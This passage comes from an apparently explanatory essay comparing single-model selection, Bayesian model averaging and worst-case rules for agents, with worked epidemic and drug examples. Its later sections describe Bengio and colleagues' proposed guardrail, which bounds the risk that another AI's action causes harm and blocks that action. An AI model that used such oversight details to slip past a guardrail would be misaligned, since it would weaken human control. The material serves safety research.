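| All types always equally common | 10 | 3,200 | 3,210 | 800 | 4,010 |
| Two weighted coin flips | 30 | 2,596 | 2,626 | 966 | 3,592 |
| Mendel's rule | 80 | 2,596 | 2,676 | 800 | 3,476 |

The first model is the shortest, but it uses about 600 more bits than necessary to record the first peas. The coin-flip model and Mendel's rule record those peas equally well, so the selection rule picks the coin-flip model, which takes 50 fewer bits to describe. More peas from the same cross would not change that gap. Each pea from the second cross takes about 0.4 more bits to record with the coin-flip model than with Mendel's rule, so after about 120 of them the choice switches to Mendel's rule. The later data correct the mistake only because somebody made the second cross.

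The third rule is to choose the model with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the data when averaged over its possible parameter values. This averaging penalises flexibility without a separate penalty term for complexity. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness untreated, and 6 of the 10 patients given a new drug recover. In a simple model, the drug has no effect, and this result has a probability of 0.21. A flexible model allows any recovery rate from 0 to 100%, all equally plausible beforehand. At its best-fitting rate, 60%, the result has a probability of 0.25. But averaged over all rates, every count from 0 to 10 has the same probability, 1/11, or about 0.09. The simple model's marginal likelihood is therefore more than twice the flexible model's. If 9 patients had recovered, the flexible model's would have been about nine times the simple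 model's.

Friston and colleagues express the same trade-off as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity measures how far the data have moved the agent's beliefs from its prior. None of this helps choose between the two epidemic models, because their rates are fixed, so there is nothing to average over, and both give the early case counts the same likelihood.

### What the convergence theorems cover

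The best-known mathematical support for simplicity comes from a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method considers every computer program that could be generating a sequence of bits, gives a program of k bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, and predicts with the weighted mixture. Although this averages over programs, defenders of a single model can still appeal to it because it shows why giving short programs more initial weight leads to good predictions.

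Suppose a program of k bits generates the sequence. The mixture then gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. That probability is also the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that the mixture gives to each bit as it arrives. Taking logarithms, the sum of all the terms −ln pₜ is at most k ln 2. Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, it follows that

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + … ≤ k ln 2

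*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives this derivation, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state the bound with a small added constant in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For a program of 1,000 bits, the errors add up to at most about 693, however long the sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for sequences that are partly random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a 2009 theorem by Marcus Hutter showing that, if the true model is among the candidates, forecasts from the single model with the minimum description length also converge to the true probabilities.

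No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and approximating it is risky. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to the ideal mixture on average and still have a total error that grows exponentially with the complexity of its environment. The proof changes the predictions only after histories that are very improbable under the mixture. These changes hardly affect the average, but in one environment those histories are certain to occur, and the predictor is wrong every time.

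The bound also weakens when only part of a sequence is predictable. If every bit comes twice, as in 00 11 00, the first bit of each pair may be random while the second is certain. The prediction errors on the second bits shrink to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns of this general kind, the errors on the predictable bits add up to infinity.

For an agent, the bound's most important limitation is that it counts only errors about what actually happens. Suppose a robot has never opened a certain door, and one program predicts a staircase behind it while another predicts a level floor. Both programs correctly predict everything the robot has seen, so their relative weights stay the same until it opens the door. The robot can have a total error of zero and still fall down the stairs the first time it goes through.

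David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962, on the merging of opinions. Two doctors are testing a drug that cures either 50% or 70% of patients. One thinks 50% nine times as probable as 70%, and the other thinks the reverse. After 70 of 100 patients recover, the data favour 70% by about 3,700 to one, and both doctors are more than 99.7% sure of it. The general theorem is about forecasts of the whole future. If P and Q are the two people's probabilities, then

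the largest value of |P(E | data so far) − Q(E | data so far)|, over all events E, tends to 0

with probability 1 according to P. The condition, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets it out, is that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that P gives zero probability to every event to which Q gives zero. If the second doctor had ruled out a 70% cure rate from the start, no number of recoveries would change her mind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that merging essentially requires this condition.

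According to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), the theorem's usual Bayesian reading is only that one forecaster believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. These are forecasts of observations, and two people who accept observationally equivalent models already agree on all of them. The theorem therefore gives them no reason ever to agree on the mechanism, or on what would follow from an action nobody takes. It doesn't show that evidence eventually brings everyone to the truth, as people sometimes assume.

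### Whether scale selects the right model

Some researchers hope that large neural networks trained on enough data will all end up with the same internal model, so that an agent need not worry much about which one it has. In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks are biased towards simple solutions.

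A representation here is the list of numbers a network converts an input into. Huh and colleagues compared the representations of vision and language models using captioned images. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap grew as the language models improved, though it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

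Later tests have given mixed results on how much the models share. A similarity score can rise by chance as networks get wider and deeper, so Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which things are close together but not on the distances between them.

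In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's was 0.135 when they were chosen from 1,024 image–caption pairs, but 0.008 when they were chosen from 15 million. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger set. For a picture of a car, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick one of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by reasoning tests, alignment also fell short of the rise that earlier models had suggested.

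On the other hand, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found convergence both among close neighbours and in a network of links that joins all the examples. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the dispute to how convergence is measured. About 88% of the links that two models shared in such a network were between nearest neighbours. A picture's ten nearest neighbours also lie much closer to it among 15 million pictures than among a thousand, which makes it harder for models to agree on them. Shi and colleagues regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

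Two studies come closer to what an agent needs. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict the results of actions in five simulated environments, giving each model a different image encoder. Models with transformer encoders mostly grew more alike during training, while one with an older design, ResNet, did not. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. But the ResNet model was also much worse at planning. It succeeded at pushing a block into place 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the best model, so it may just have learned less.

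In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the better models had more similar representations. On very different molecules, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. By some measures, these representations were more alike than those of familiar materials, even though the models' energy predictions were worse. Agreement between large models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about inputs unlike their training data.

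Even full convergence would not solve the main problem. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge on the joint distribution of events, and their proof concerns how often things occur together. The proof holds strictly only if each kind of observation preserves all the information about the events. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that such a distribution does not determine the effects of actions. McCormick grants that larger datasets often help, because they may include new settings, experiments or measurements. He argues that when they do, researchers should identify what was new and test whether it answers the question.

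### Simplicity as an assumption

Which model is simplest depends on the language that describes it. Suppose a tracker has recorded an object at two points, one mile east and one mile north of a radio mast. A straight line passes through both points, and so does a circle around the mast. In terms of miles east (x) and north (y), the line is shorter to write:

line: x + y = 1; circle: x² + y² = 1

In terms of distance from the mast (r) and angle (θ), the circle is shorter:

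line: r = 1/(cos θ + sin θ); circle: r = 1

Midway between the two points, the line puts the object 0.71 miles from the mast and the circle puts it a full mile away.

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can affect the length of a model's shortest description. Between any two general-purpose languages, that length differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. Enough data will outweigh the constant if the models predict different observations, but no amount of data will if they are observationally equivalent, so the choice of language can then permanently determine which model is selected.

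The resulting confidence can be extreme. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ for a hypothesis of length L. The coin-flip hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than Mendel's rule, so this prior favors it by about a quadrillion to one before any peas are observed, and the first 1,600 peas leave those odds unchanged.

McCormick accepts that preferring simpler models often helps science. But among observationally equivalent models, this preference is an assumption, and he wants anyone who relies on it to state how they measure simplicity, which alternatives remain without the assumption, and what test could tell them apart.

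Defenders can reply that nobody learns without assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all logically possible worlds, no method predicts unseen cases better than any other, and McCormick himself cites this line of argument. Preferring simple models has also worked well in the past. An agent therefore needs assumptions, but this does not show that it should act as though they were certain.

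Bengio objects that ordinary training commits a network to one model without anyone having decided that it should. A network trained to maximise likelihood or reward may settle on one of many explanations that fit equally well and then be confidently wrong. The argument that people can inspect and refute a single model is also weaker here, because they mostly cannot read the explanation in a network's weights as they can read Mendel's rule.

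### Acting on the likelier model

Suppose the health officials give Model A a probability of 0.4. Under the rule, they act on Model B because it is more likely, and so choose partial closure, which is best under B. But partial closure has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, while full closure has a loss of 40 under either model. The rule leads to this mistake whenever the probability of A is between one third and one half, because it uses the probabilities only to rank the models and doesn't account for how much worse one error is than the other.

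If A is true, the officials will probably find out soon. After two weeks of partial closure, cases will have doubled, whereas B predicted they would fall to a quarter. The officials can then switch to full closure, but they will start it with twice as many infectious people.

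## The case for averaging over models

An agent that averages over its models does more than rank them by probability. It works out how bad the outcome of each action would be under every model, then gives more weight to the results from more probable models.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) gave the classic account of this method in *Bayesian model averaging*. They complained that analysts usually pick one model from several and then calculate as though it had generated the data. Because the analysts ignore their uncertainty about that choice, they are overconfident and take bigger risks than they realise.

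### From weights to a decision

The calculation starts by giving each model M a posterior probability, which serves as its weight:

P(M | data) = P(data | M) × P(M) ÷ (the sum of P(data | M) × P(M) over all the models)

Here P(M) is the prior and P(data | M) is the marginal likelihood. In the drug trial where 6 of 10 patients recovered, the marginal likelihood was 0.205 for the simple model, in which the drug has no effect, and 0.091 for the flexible model, which allows any recovery rate. With equal priors, the simple model's weight is 0.205/(0.205 + 0.091), or 0.69, and the flexible model's is 0.31.

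The agent then uses these weights to average the models' predictions of any future observation y:

P(y | data) = the sum of P(y | data, M) × P(M | data) over all the models

The simple model gives the next patient a 50% chance of recovery. The flexible model gives 58%, so the averaged prediction is 0.69 × 50% + 0.31 × 58%, or about 53%.

To choose an action a, the agent averages losses in the same way and takes the action with the smallest result:

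expected loss of a = the sum of P(M | data) × loss(a, M) over all the models

The health officials' early case counts left the probability of Model A at its prior value, 0.2. Partial closure therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Full closure has a loss of 40 under either model, so partial closure is better. If p is the probability of Model A, the expected loss of partial closure is 10 + 90p. Full closure is better when p is greater than 1/3, because the expected loss of partial closure then exceeds 40.

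Small errors in the weights do little harm near that threshold, because the two options are almost equally good. An official who puts p at 0.30 when the evidence supports 0.36 will choose partial closure, with an expected loss of 42.4 instead of 40.

### Calculating the weights

For a complicated model, averaging the likelihood over every possible parameter value can take a great deal of computing. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. For a model with k adjustable parameters and n observations, it amounts to

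marginal likelihood ≈ likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values ÷ n^(k/2)

The BIC is −2 times the natural logarithm of the right-hand side. In the drug trial, the flexible model has one parameter and a best-fit likelihood of 0.251. Dividing by √10 gives 0.079, fairly close to the exact 0.091. The simple model has no adjustable parameters, so its likelihood stays at 0.205. The approximation gives it a weight of 0.72, compared with the exact 0.69.

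The shortcut leaves out the prior over parameter values, which can matter. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover. The simple model's marginal likelihood is 0.0108. The flexible model's is 0.0099 if all recovery rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible beforehand, so the data slightly favour the simple model. But if the modeller allows only rates between 40% and 80%, the flexible model's marginal likelihood is 2.5 times as high, and the data favour it by more than two to one. The estimated recovery rate hardly changes. If 60% of a million patients recovered, the narrower range would still multiply the flexible model's marginal likelihood by 2.5, although the evidence against the simple model would already be overwhelming. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), a survey of these methods, warns that model weights are sensitive to prior assumptions and that larger samples do not remove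 this sensitivity.

The number of models is another difficulty. *The Gaussian linear model*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with ten possible explanatory variables. Each can be included or left out, which makes 1,024 models, few enough for a computer to weigh them all. Thirty variables would make over a billion.

Programs search for the models with the most weight and ignore the others. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes new equations whenever the existing ones predict badly. The rest of the system assigns each candidate a weight, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for some problems. It then keeps the candidates with the most weight and averages their predictions. Murphy acknowledges that this can discard a model that would have been useful later.

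### Why an averaged number is not enough

With a weight of 0.2 on A, the average of the two predicted peaks is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6.3%, or about 11% of the population infectious at once. Neither model predicts a peak close to that. If one infectious person in twenty needs a hospital bed, a planner in a city of a million who prepares for the average will provide about 5,500 beds, when the city will need either 15,000 or just over 3,000.

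Averaging the models' rates instead of their peaks gives yet another answer. The average contact rate is 0.54 and the average recovery rate is 0.34, and an epidemic with those rates peaks at 8%.

An average can even have the wrong shape. If the officials halve contacts, cases rise steadily under A and fall steadily under B. The averaged forecast falls to 60% of the starting level after two weeks, then rises to about 1.6 times the starting level by week six. Anyone who saw only this curve would expect a second wave, which neither model predicts.

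The agent therefore has to keep every model's prediction with its weight and average only at the end, over the losses. Banner and Higgs (2017) make a related point about regression, where analysts often average a variable's coefficient across models. In a model of blood pressure that includes body weight, the coefficient for exercise describes the difference exercise makes among people of the same weight. Without body weight, the coefficient also includes any effect exercise has through making people thinner, so the average of the two coefficients describes neither quantity.

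### The arguments for averaging

If the weights are right, no other forecast has a better average score. Suppose the officials halve contacts and want to know whether cases will be higher in two weeks. Allowing for noisy counts, say that A gives this a probability of 95% and B 5%. The averaged forecast is then 23%. The logarithmic score charges a forecaster −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the weights are right, cases will be higher 23% of the time, and the average charges are:

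| Forecast | Average charge, in bits |
|---|---|
| Model A alone (95%) | 3.34 |
| Model B alone (5%) | 1.05 |
| Averaged (23%) | 0.78 |

This holds generally, because the event's real probability is always the best forecast under this score, and the averaged forecast equals that probability when the weights are right. In their review of the method's use, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) credit the result to David Madigan and Adrian Raftery.

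The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the weights are right. If B is true, B's own forecast scores better than the mixture, at 0.29 bits against 0.46. But the possible loss is limited, because the mixture gives any series of observations at least 0.2 times the probability that A gives it, and at least 0.8 times the probability that B gives it. An official who keeps updating the weights will therefore score at most 2.3 bits worse than A in total, and at most 0.32 bits worse than B, over any number of forecasts. Solomonoff's bound rests on the same reasoning, and neither guarantee covers the effects of actions that are never taken.

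In practice the gains vary. Hoeting and colleagues report that averaging predicted new data better in their examples. David Draper, a statistician whose comments appeared with their paper, was less impressed by one example, in which several methods sorted patients with liver disease into risk groups. Of the patients that averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 72% of those placed there by the single most probable model, but the standard errors were five to six percentage points. Draper suggested that averaging helps less when there are many observations for each explanatory variable.

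Another argument appeals to consistency. In 1954 Leonard Savage set out conditions that he thought any reasonable person's choices should meet. One is that if you would prefer full closure whether you learned that A is true or that B is true, you should also prefer it when you don't know which is true. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as though they had probabilities and were maximising expected utility. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) cites a version for causal models, in which an agent whose preferences among interventions meet certain conditions acts as though it had a utility function and a probability for each causal model.

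Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion around 1950 without assuming that the decision-maker has any beliefs. Suppose an adviser proposes a third plan, with a loss of 75 if A is true and 35 if B is true. Tossing a coin to choose between partial and full closure has an expected loss of 70 if A is true and 25 if B is true. The coin toss is better in both cases, so nobody should adopt the third plan. No probability for A makes the third plan the best on average, either. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under some technical conditions, any rule that no other rule beats in this way minimises expected loss for some prior, or is a limit of rules that do.

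These theorems give only limited support for averaging. They show that a sensible agent acts as though it were averaging with some set of weights, but not which weights it should use. For example, full closure is the best choice for every p above 1/3, and an official who simply assumes the worst would choose it too.

Finally, averaging allows an agent to act before the evidence shows which model is true. *Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (2020) gives the example of someone at a railway station, whose estimate combines several hypotheses and shifts when an announcement changes their probabilities. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to build an AI system on this principle. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain its data and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. It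 could calculate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. If a theory with a weight of 3% predicts a disaster, such a system would report a risk of about 3%, while a system that relied only on the leading theory might report none.

### From predictions to policies

In the example so far, the officials make only one choice. An agent that acts many times also learns from the results, so it needs a policy, a rule that selects each action based on what has already happened.

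The usual framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, given the current state and action. In a Bayes-adaptive problem, the agent doesn't know those probabilities and has a belief b, which gives a weight to each possible MDP. *EUBRL* (2025) explains the standard solution, which is to treat the belief as part of the state. The value V of being in state s with belief b is then

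V(s, b) = max over actions of (expected reward + γ × expected value of V(s′, b′))

Here s′ is the next state, b′ is the agent's belief after updating on the result, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The expectations use the weights in b. Since the formula includes b′, an action that teaches the agent something useful has a higher value, so the agent needs no separate reward for exploring.

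Exact solutions are rarely possible, because there are too many beliefs the agent could come to hold. One approximation is to draw a single MDP at random from the posterior, act as though it were true for a whole episode, and then update. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version that uses three language models. One generates a plausible environment, another chooses actions as though that environment were real, and the third keeps a written summary of what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain. The summary replaces real posterior probabilities, which makes the method practical but less rigorous.

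Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) applied this approach in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* to agents that train in a limited set of situations and then have to act in new ones. Even an agent that can see everything around it doesn't know which of the environments compatible with its training it is now in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Each episode takes place in a single environment drawn from the posterior. If the prior is right, an agent's average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward in the real new situation.

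Ghosh and colleagues' main example is a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or has guessed 20 times. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right label. The researchers trained a standard agent on 10,000 pictures and found that when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step.

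Suppose the agent's posterior for a new picture is 64% shirt and 36% coat. An agent that remembers its guesses should say "shirt", and then "coat" if that is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues prove that trying the labels in order, from most to least probable, is the best policy for such an agent. They also prove that an agent without memory should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the posteriors. The square roots here are 0.8 and 0.6, so it should say "shirt" with probability 4/7.

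| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 7.2 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 1.00 |
| "Shirt" 4/7 of the time, without memory | 0.96 |
| "Shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

Of the policies that ignore what has happened so far, only "always shirt" and "always coat" are optimal in some possible environment, and both do far worse than tossing a coin.

In a second example, the best policy takes an action that is not optimal in any of the possible environments. An agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or make one of two switches. In one environment, the first switch earns 1 and the second loses 2, and in the other the rewards are reversed. If the environments are equally likely, each switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so an agent without memory should always stay.

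An agent with memory can do much better. Over ten steps, it can try one switch, learn from the reward which environment it is in, and choose the right switch nine times, for an expected total of 8.5. If another action reveals the environment but gives a reward of −0.1, the best policy is to take that action first, for a total of 8.9, although an agent that already knew its environment would never take it. An agent that finds the best plan for each model separately and then picks one of those plans can therefore miss some of the most valuable actions, such as running a test or keeping an option open, because they may not appear in any of the plans.

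Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP, on four video games with randomly generated levels. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. LEEP scored higher than a standard method on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. Training four policies separately and mixing them also beat the standard method in the maze game, but scored lower than LEEP. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate a posterior.

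Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data. Most methods for doing this teach agents to avoid actions that the data do not cover. In a simple test, agents chose between two slot machines. The first paid out half the time, and the data contained nothing about the second. A sufficiently cautious agent always played the first machine. An agent that averaged over models briefly tried the second and kept playing it if it paid more. It lost a little when the second machine was worse and gained much more when it was better.

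On 33 sets of data from simulated robots, the averaging method, which used an ensemble of 100 models as its posterior, had mixed results:

| Type of data | Datasets on which averaging was among the best methods |
|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | 5 of 11 |
| Fair behaviour, moderate variety | 5 of 7 |
| Fair behaviour, little variety | 3 of 15 |

On one dataset with little variety, adding a penalty for uncertainty nearly doubled the averaging agent's score, from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by checking results in the true environment, which is common practice in the field but impossible for an agent with only recorded data.

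Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a problem with four equally probable answers. A fixed policy finds the right one a quarter of the time, while a policy that tries a different answer whenever one earns no reward always finds it. They trained small language models to switch strategies like this when solving mathematics problems. The models did better than those trained by a standard method, GRPO, and used up to 50% fewer tokens (pieces of text). Real use is harder than the theoretical example, because the model is not told when an answer is wrong and has to judge from its own reasoning. *ECHO* (2026) applies similar methods to language agents that ask questions. These agents may know how their environment works, but they have to find out what the current task is.

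### Weights that never move

The most serious objection to averaging is that models that predict the same observations keep their prior odds however much data arrives. The officials' 0.2 and 0.8 come entirely from their prior, so the resulting 28 looks more precise than the evidence justifies.

The weights can also depend on how someone chose to list the models. With only A and B on the list and equal priors, A has a probability of 1/2, and full closure is the better choice. If a colleague adds two slight variants of B and gives all four models equal priors, A's probability falls to 1/4 and partial closure becomes better, even though nobody has learned anything new about the disease.

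Defenders can reply that the officials have to choose something, and that by Wald's theorem any choice that is not wasteful corresponds to some weights. Stating the weights at least lets other people challenge them and lets the officials check how much the decision depends on them. Everyone who gives A a probability below 1/3 should choose partial closure, so an official who says 0.1 and another who says 0.3 should still act the same way. This is a good reply when the plausible priors all fall on one side of the threshold. When they fall on both sides, officials who average with different priors can still disagree about what to do.

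An averaging agent also may not gather the evidence that would change its weights. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Every sunrise fits that belief. Even if the tribe gave the belief a probability of only 1%, skipping the ritual once would have a higher expected loss than performing it, as long as losing the sun is more than a hundred times as bad as getting up early. A tribe that planned ahead might still skip the ritual once as a test, since a sunrise would spare it all the later rituals, but not if it thought the possible loss was great enough.

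### Weights that move too far

The opposite problem arises when the models do predict different observations. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, notes that the method assumes exactly one of the models generated all the data, and the weights express only uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to a single model, so averaging becomes what he calls "soft model selection". If one classifier is wrong 20% of the time and another 19.99%, the second will eventually have all the weight.

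In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each candidate model uses only one circle. A majority vote among the three models classifies every point correctly. Averaging over the models initially gives results close to that vote, but with more data it shifts weight to the model that fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls.

An agent should want this concentration if one of the models is true. If none is, Minka proposes applying the same Bayesian calculation to combinations of the models, so that "an equal vote of all three" becomes one of the candidates. Stacking instead weights models by their predictive performance, and whether to do that is part of the wider problem of misspecification.

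Another danger for an agent is that weight can shift between models for reasons unrelated to the decision. Suppose Model B allows for the weekend dip in reported cases and Model A does not, and that this makes each day's count 1.2 times as probable under B on average. After 30 days, B's odds have grown about 240-fold, and A's probability has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.1%. The officials would then be almost certain that people stay infectious for two and a half days, even though B gained this weight only by allowing for laboratories closing at weekends. They can avoid this by giving A the same weekend correction, so that the two models differ only in the rates that determine what a closure would do.

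## The case for guarding against the worst plausible model

An averaging agent gives little influence to a model with a small weight, even if that weight comes from a prior nobody can defend. The health officials chose partial closure because they gave Model A a probability of only 0.2. If A is true, the hospitals will overflow, and revising the weights afterwards will not reverse the deaths. A more cautious official would look at every model the evidence leaves plausible and choose the action whose worst result is the least bad.

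*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance that an action causes harm at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is about 10%, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can never be below the true risk, because one of the members has the correct theory.

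Someone who averages can reply that irreversible harm should just be assigned a larger loss. If partial closure had a loss of 1,000 under Model A instead of 100, full closure would have the lower average loss whenever A's probability was above 3%. But then the decision depends on whether that probability is 2% or 4%, which the officials cannot tell from the early case counts. They also cannot rely on learning from a mistake if they cannot undo it.

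### Worst cases, regrets and ambiguity

The simplest cautious rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Partial closure can lose up to 100 and full closure up to 40, so the rule favors full closure regardless of how probable each model is.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, developed a version for people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on one prior. Such a person has a set C of priors and judges an action f by the least favourable of them:

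value of f = the smallest expected utility of f under any prior in C

If the officials think A's probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the expected loss of partial closure is between 19 and 55. They compare the 55 with the expected loss of 40 from full closure, and choose full closure. If their range were 0.1 to 0.3, the highest expected loss of partial closure would be 37, and they would choose partial closure.

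Savage's conditions do not allow this, because they lead to a single probability for each event. But many people break them. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains that, since red and black would both have to be less likely than one half in the second urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened one of the usual conditions and proved that anyone who meets the revised conditions acts as though they had a set of priors and judged each option by the prior that made it look worst.

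According to lecture slides from cemmap, a research centre in London, Savage called the worst-loss rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 because it can make someone act as though completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence comes in. He did not think minimax regret had this problem. That rule chooses the action whose largest regret under any of the models is smallest, where regret is the action's loss minus the loss of the best action under the same model.

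| | Worst loss | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial closure | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Full closure | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Both rules choose full closure here. If full closure had a loss of 80, the worst-loss rule would still choose it, although it would save only 20 if A were true and waste 70 if B were true. Minimax regret would choose partial closure instead.

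The invented drug records from earlier also show how the rules differ. Of 1,000 patients, between 215 and 925 would survive if all of them took the drug, and between 227 and 517 if none did. An AI following the worst-loss rule would withhold the drug, because the fewest survivors without it is 227, compared with 215 with it. An AI following minimax regret would give the drug, because withholding it could lead to as many as 698 more deaths than giving it, while giving it could lead to at most 302 more than withholding it. Giving it to a random 70% of new patients lowers the worst regret further, to about 211. The worst-loss rule happens to be right here, because the drug kills more people than it saves in the model behind those figures, but an AI using either rule couldn't learn that from the records.

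*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a general version of Savage's complaint. In the problems it covers, the worst-loss rule keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Wald's weaker standard requires only that no other rule does at least as well in all cases and better in some. Every rule meets that standard in these problems, so it can't help choose among them.

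Minimax regret has its own defect, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between two others. Suppose full closure has a loss of 54. Its worst regret is 44, against 46 for partial closure, so the officials choose full closure. They then add the option of doing nothing, which has a loss of 150 if A is true and 5 if B is true. The worst regret of full closure rises to 49 while that of partial closure stays at 46, so the officials switch to partial closure.

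A gentler rule is the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed:

value of f = the average of φ(expected utility of f under M) over the models M, weighted by their probabilities

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ curves so that bad results count extra, the agent is cautious. For example, the officials could square each model's expected loss before averaging. Partial closure then scores 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 2,080 and full closure scores 1,600, so full closure is better because its score is lower. With squares, full closure is better whenever A's probability is above about 15%, instead of a third. With fourth powers, the threshold is about 3%. This method separates what people believe, which the weights represent, from how much they dislike not knowing, which φ represents.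 But it still needs the weights, so it reduces the damage from an arbitrary prior without removing the prior.

### A bound on the risk of harm

Bengio and colleagues want to use the worst case in a guardrail, a program that blocks another AI's actions when they are too dangerous. The guardrail must calculate an upper limit on the real probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. It considers only plausible theories, because using the worst of all conceivable ones would block every action.

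To construct the set, rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the set if

its posterior ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

For the officials, Model B comes first and always stays in, because 0.8 is at least α × 0.8. Model A stays in only if 0.2 ≥ α × (0.8 + 0.2), which means α can be at most 0.2. The guardrail therefore evaluates partial closure by what would happen under A when α is 0.1, but leaves A out when α is 0.3.

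Bengio and colleagues prove the following bound, assuming that the true theory is among the candidates. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

at every moment and for every action. The proof follows w, the posterior of the true theory, or rather 1/w. Suppose the true theory is that a coin is fair, a rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time, and each has a weight of 0.5. Then 1/w is 2. If the coin lands heads, w falls to 0.36 and 1/w rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, w rises to 0.83 and 1/w falls to 1.2. Since the coin really is fair, the average of the two results is 2, the same as before. With any other theories and data, too, 1/w never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

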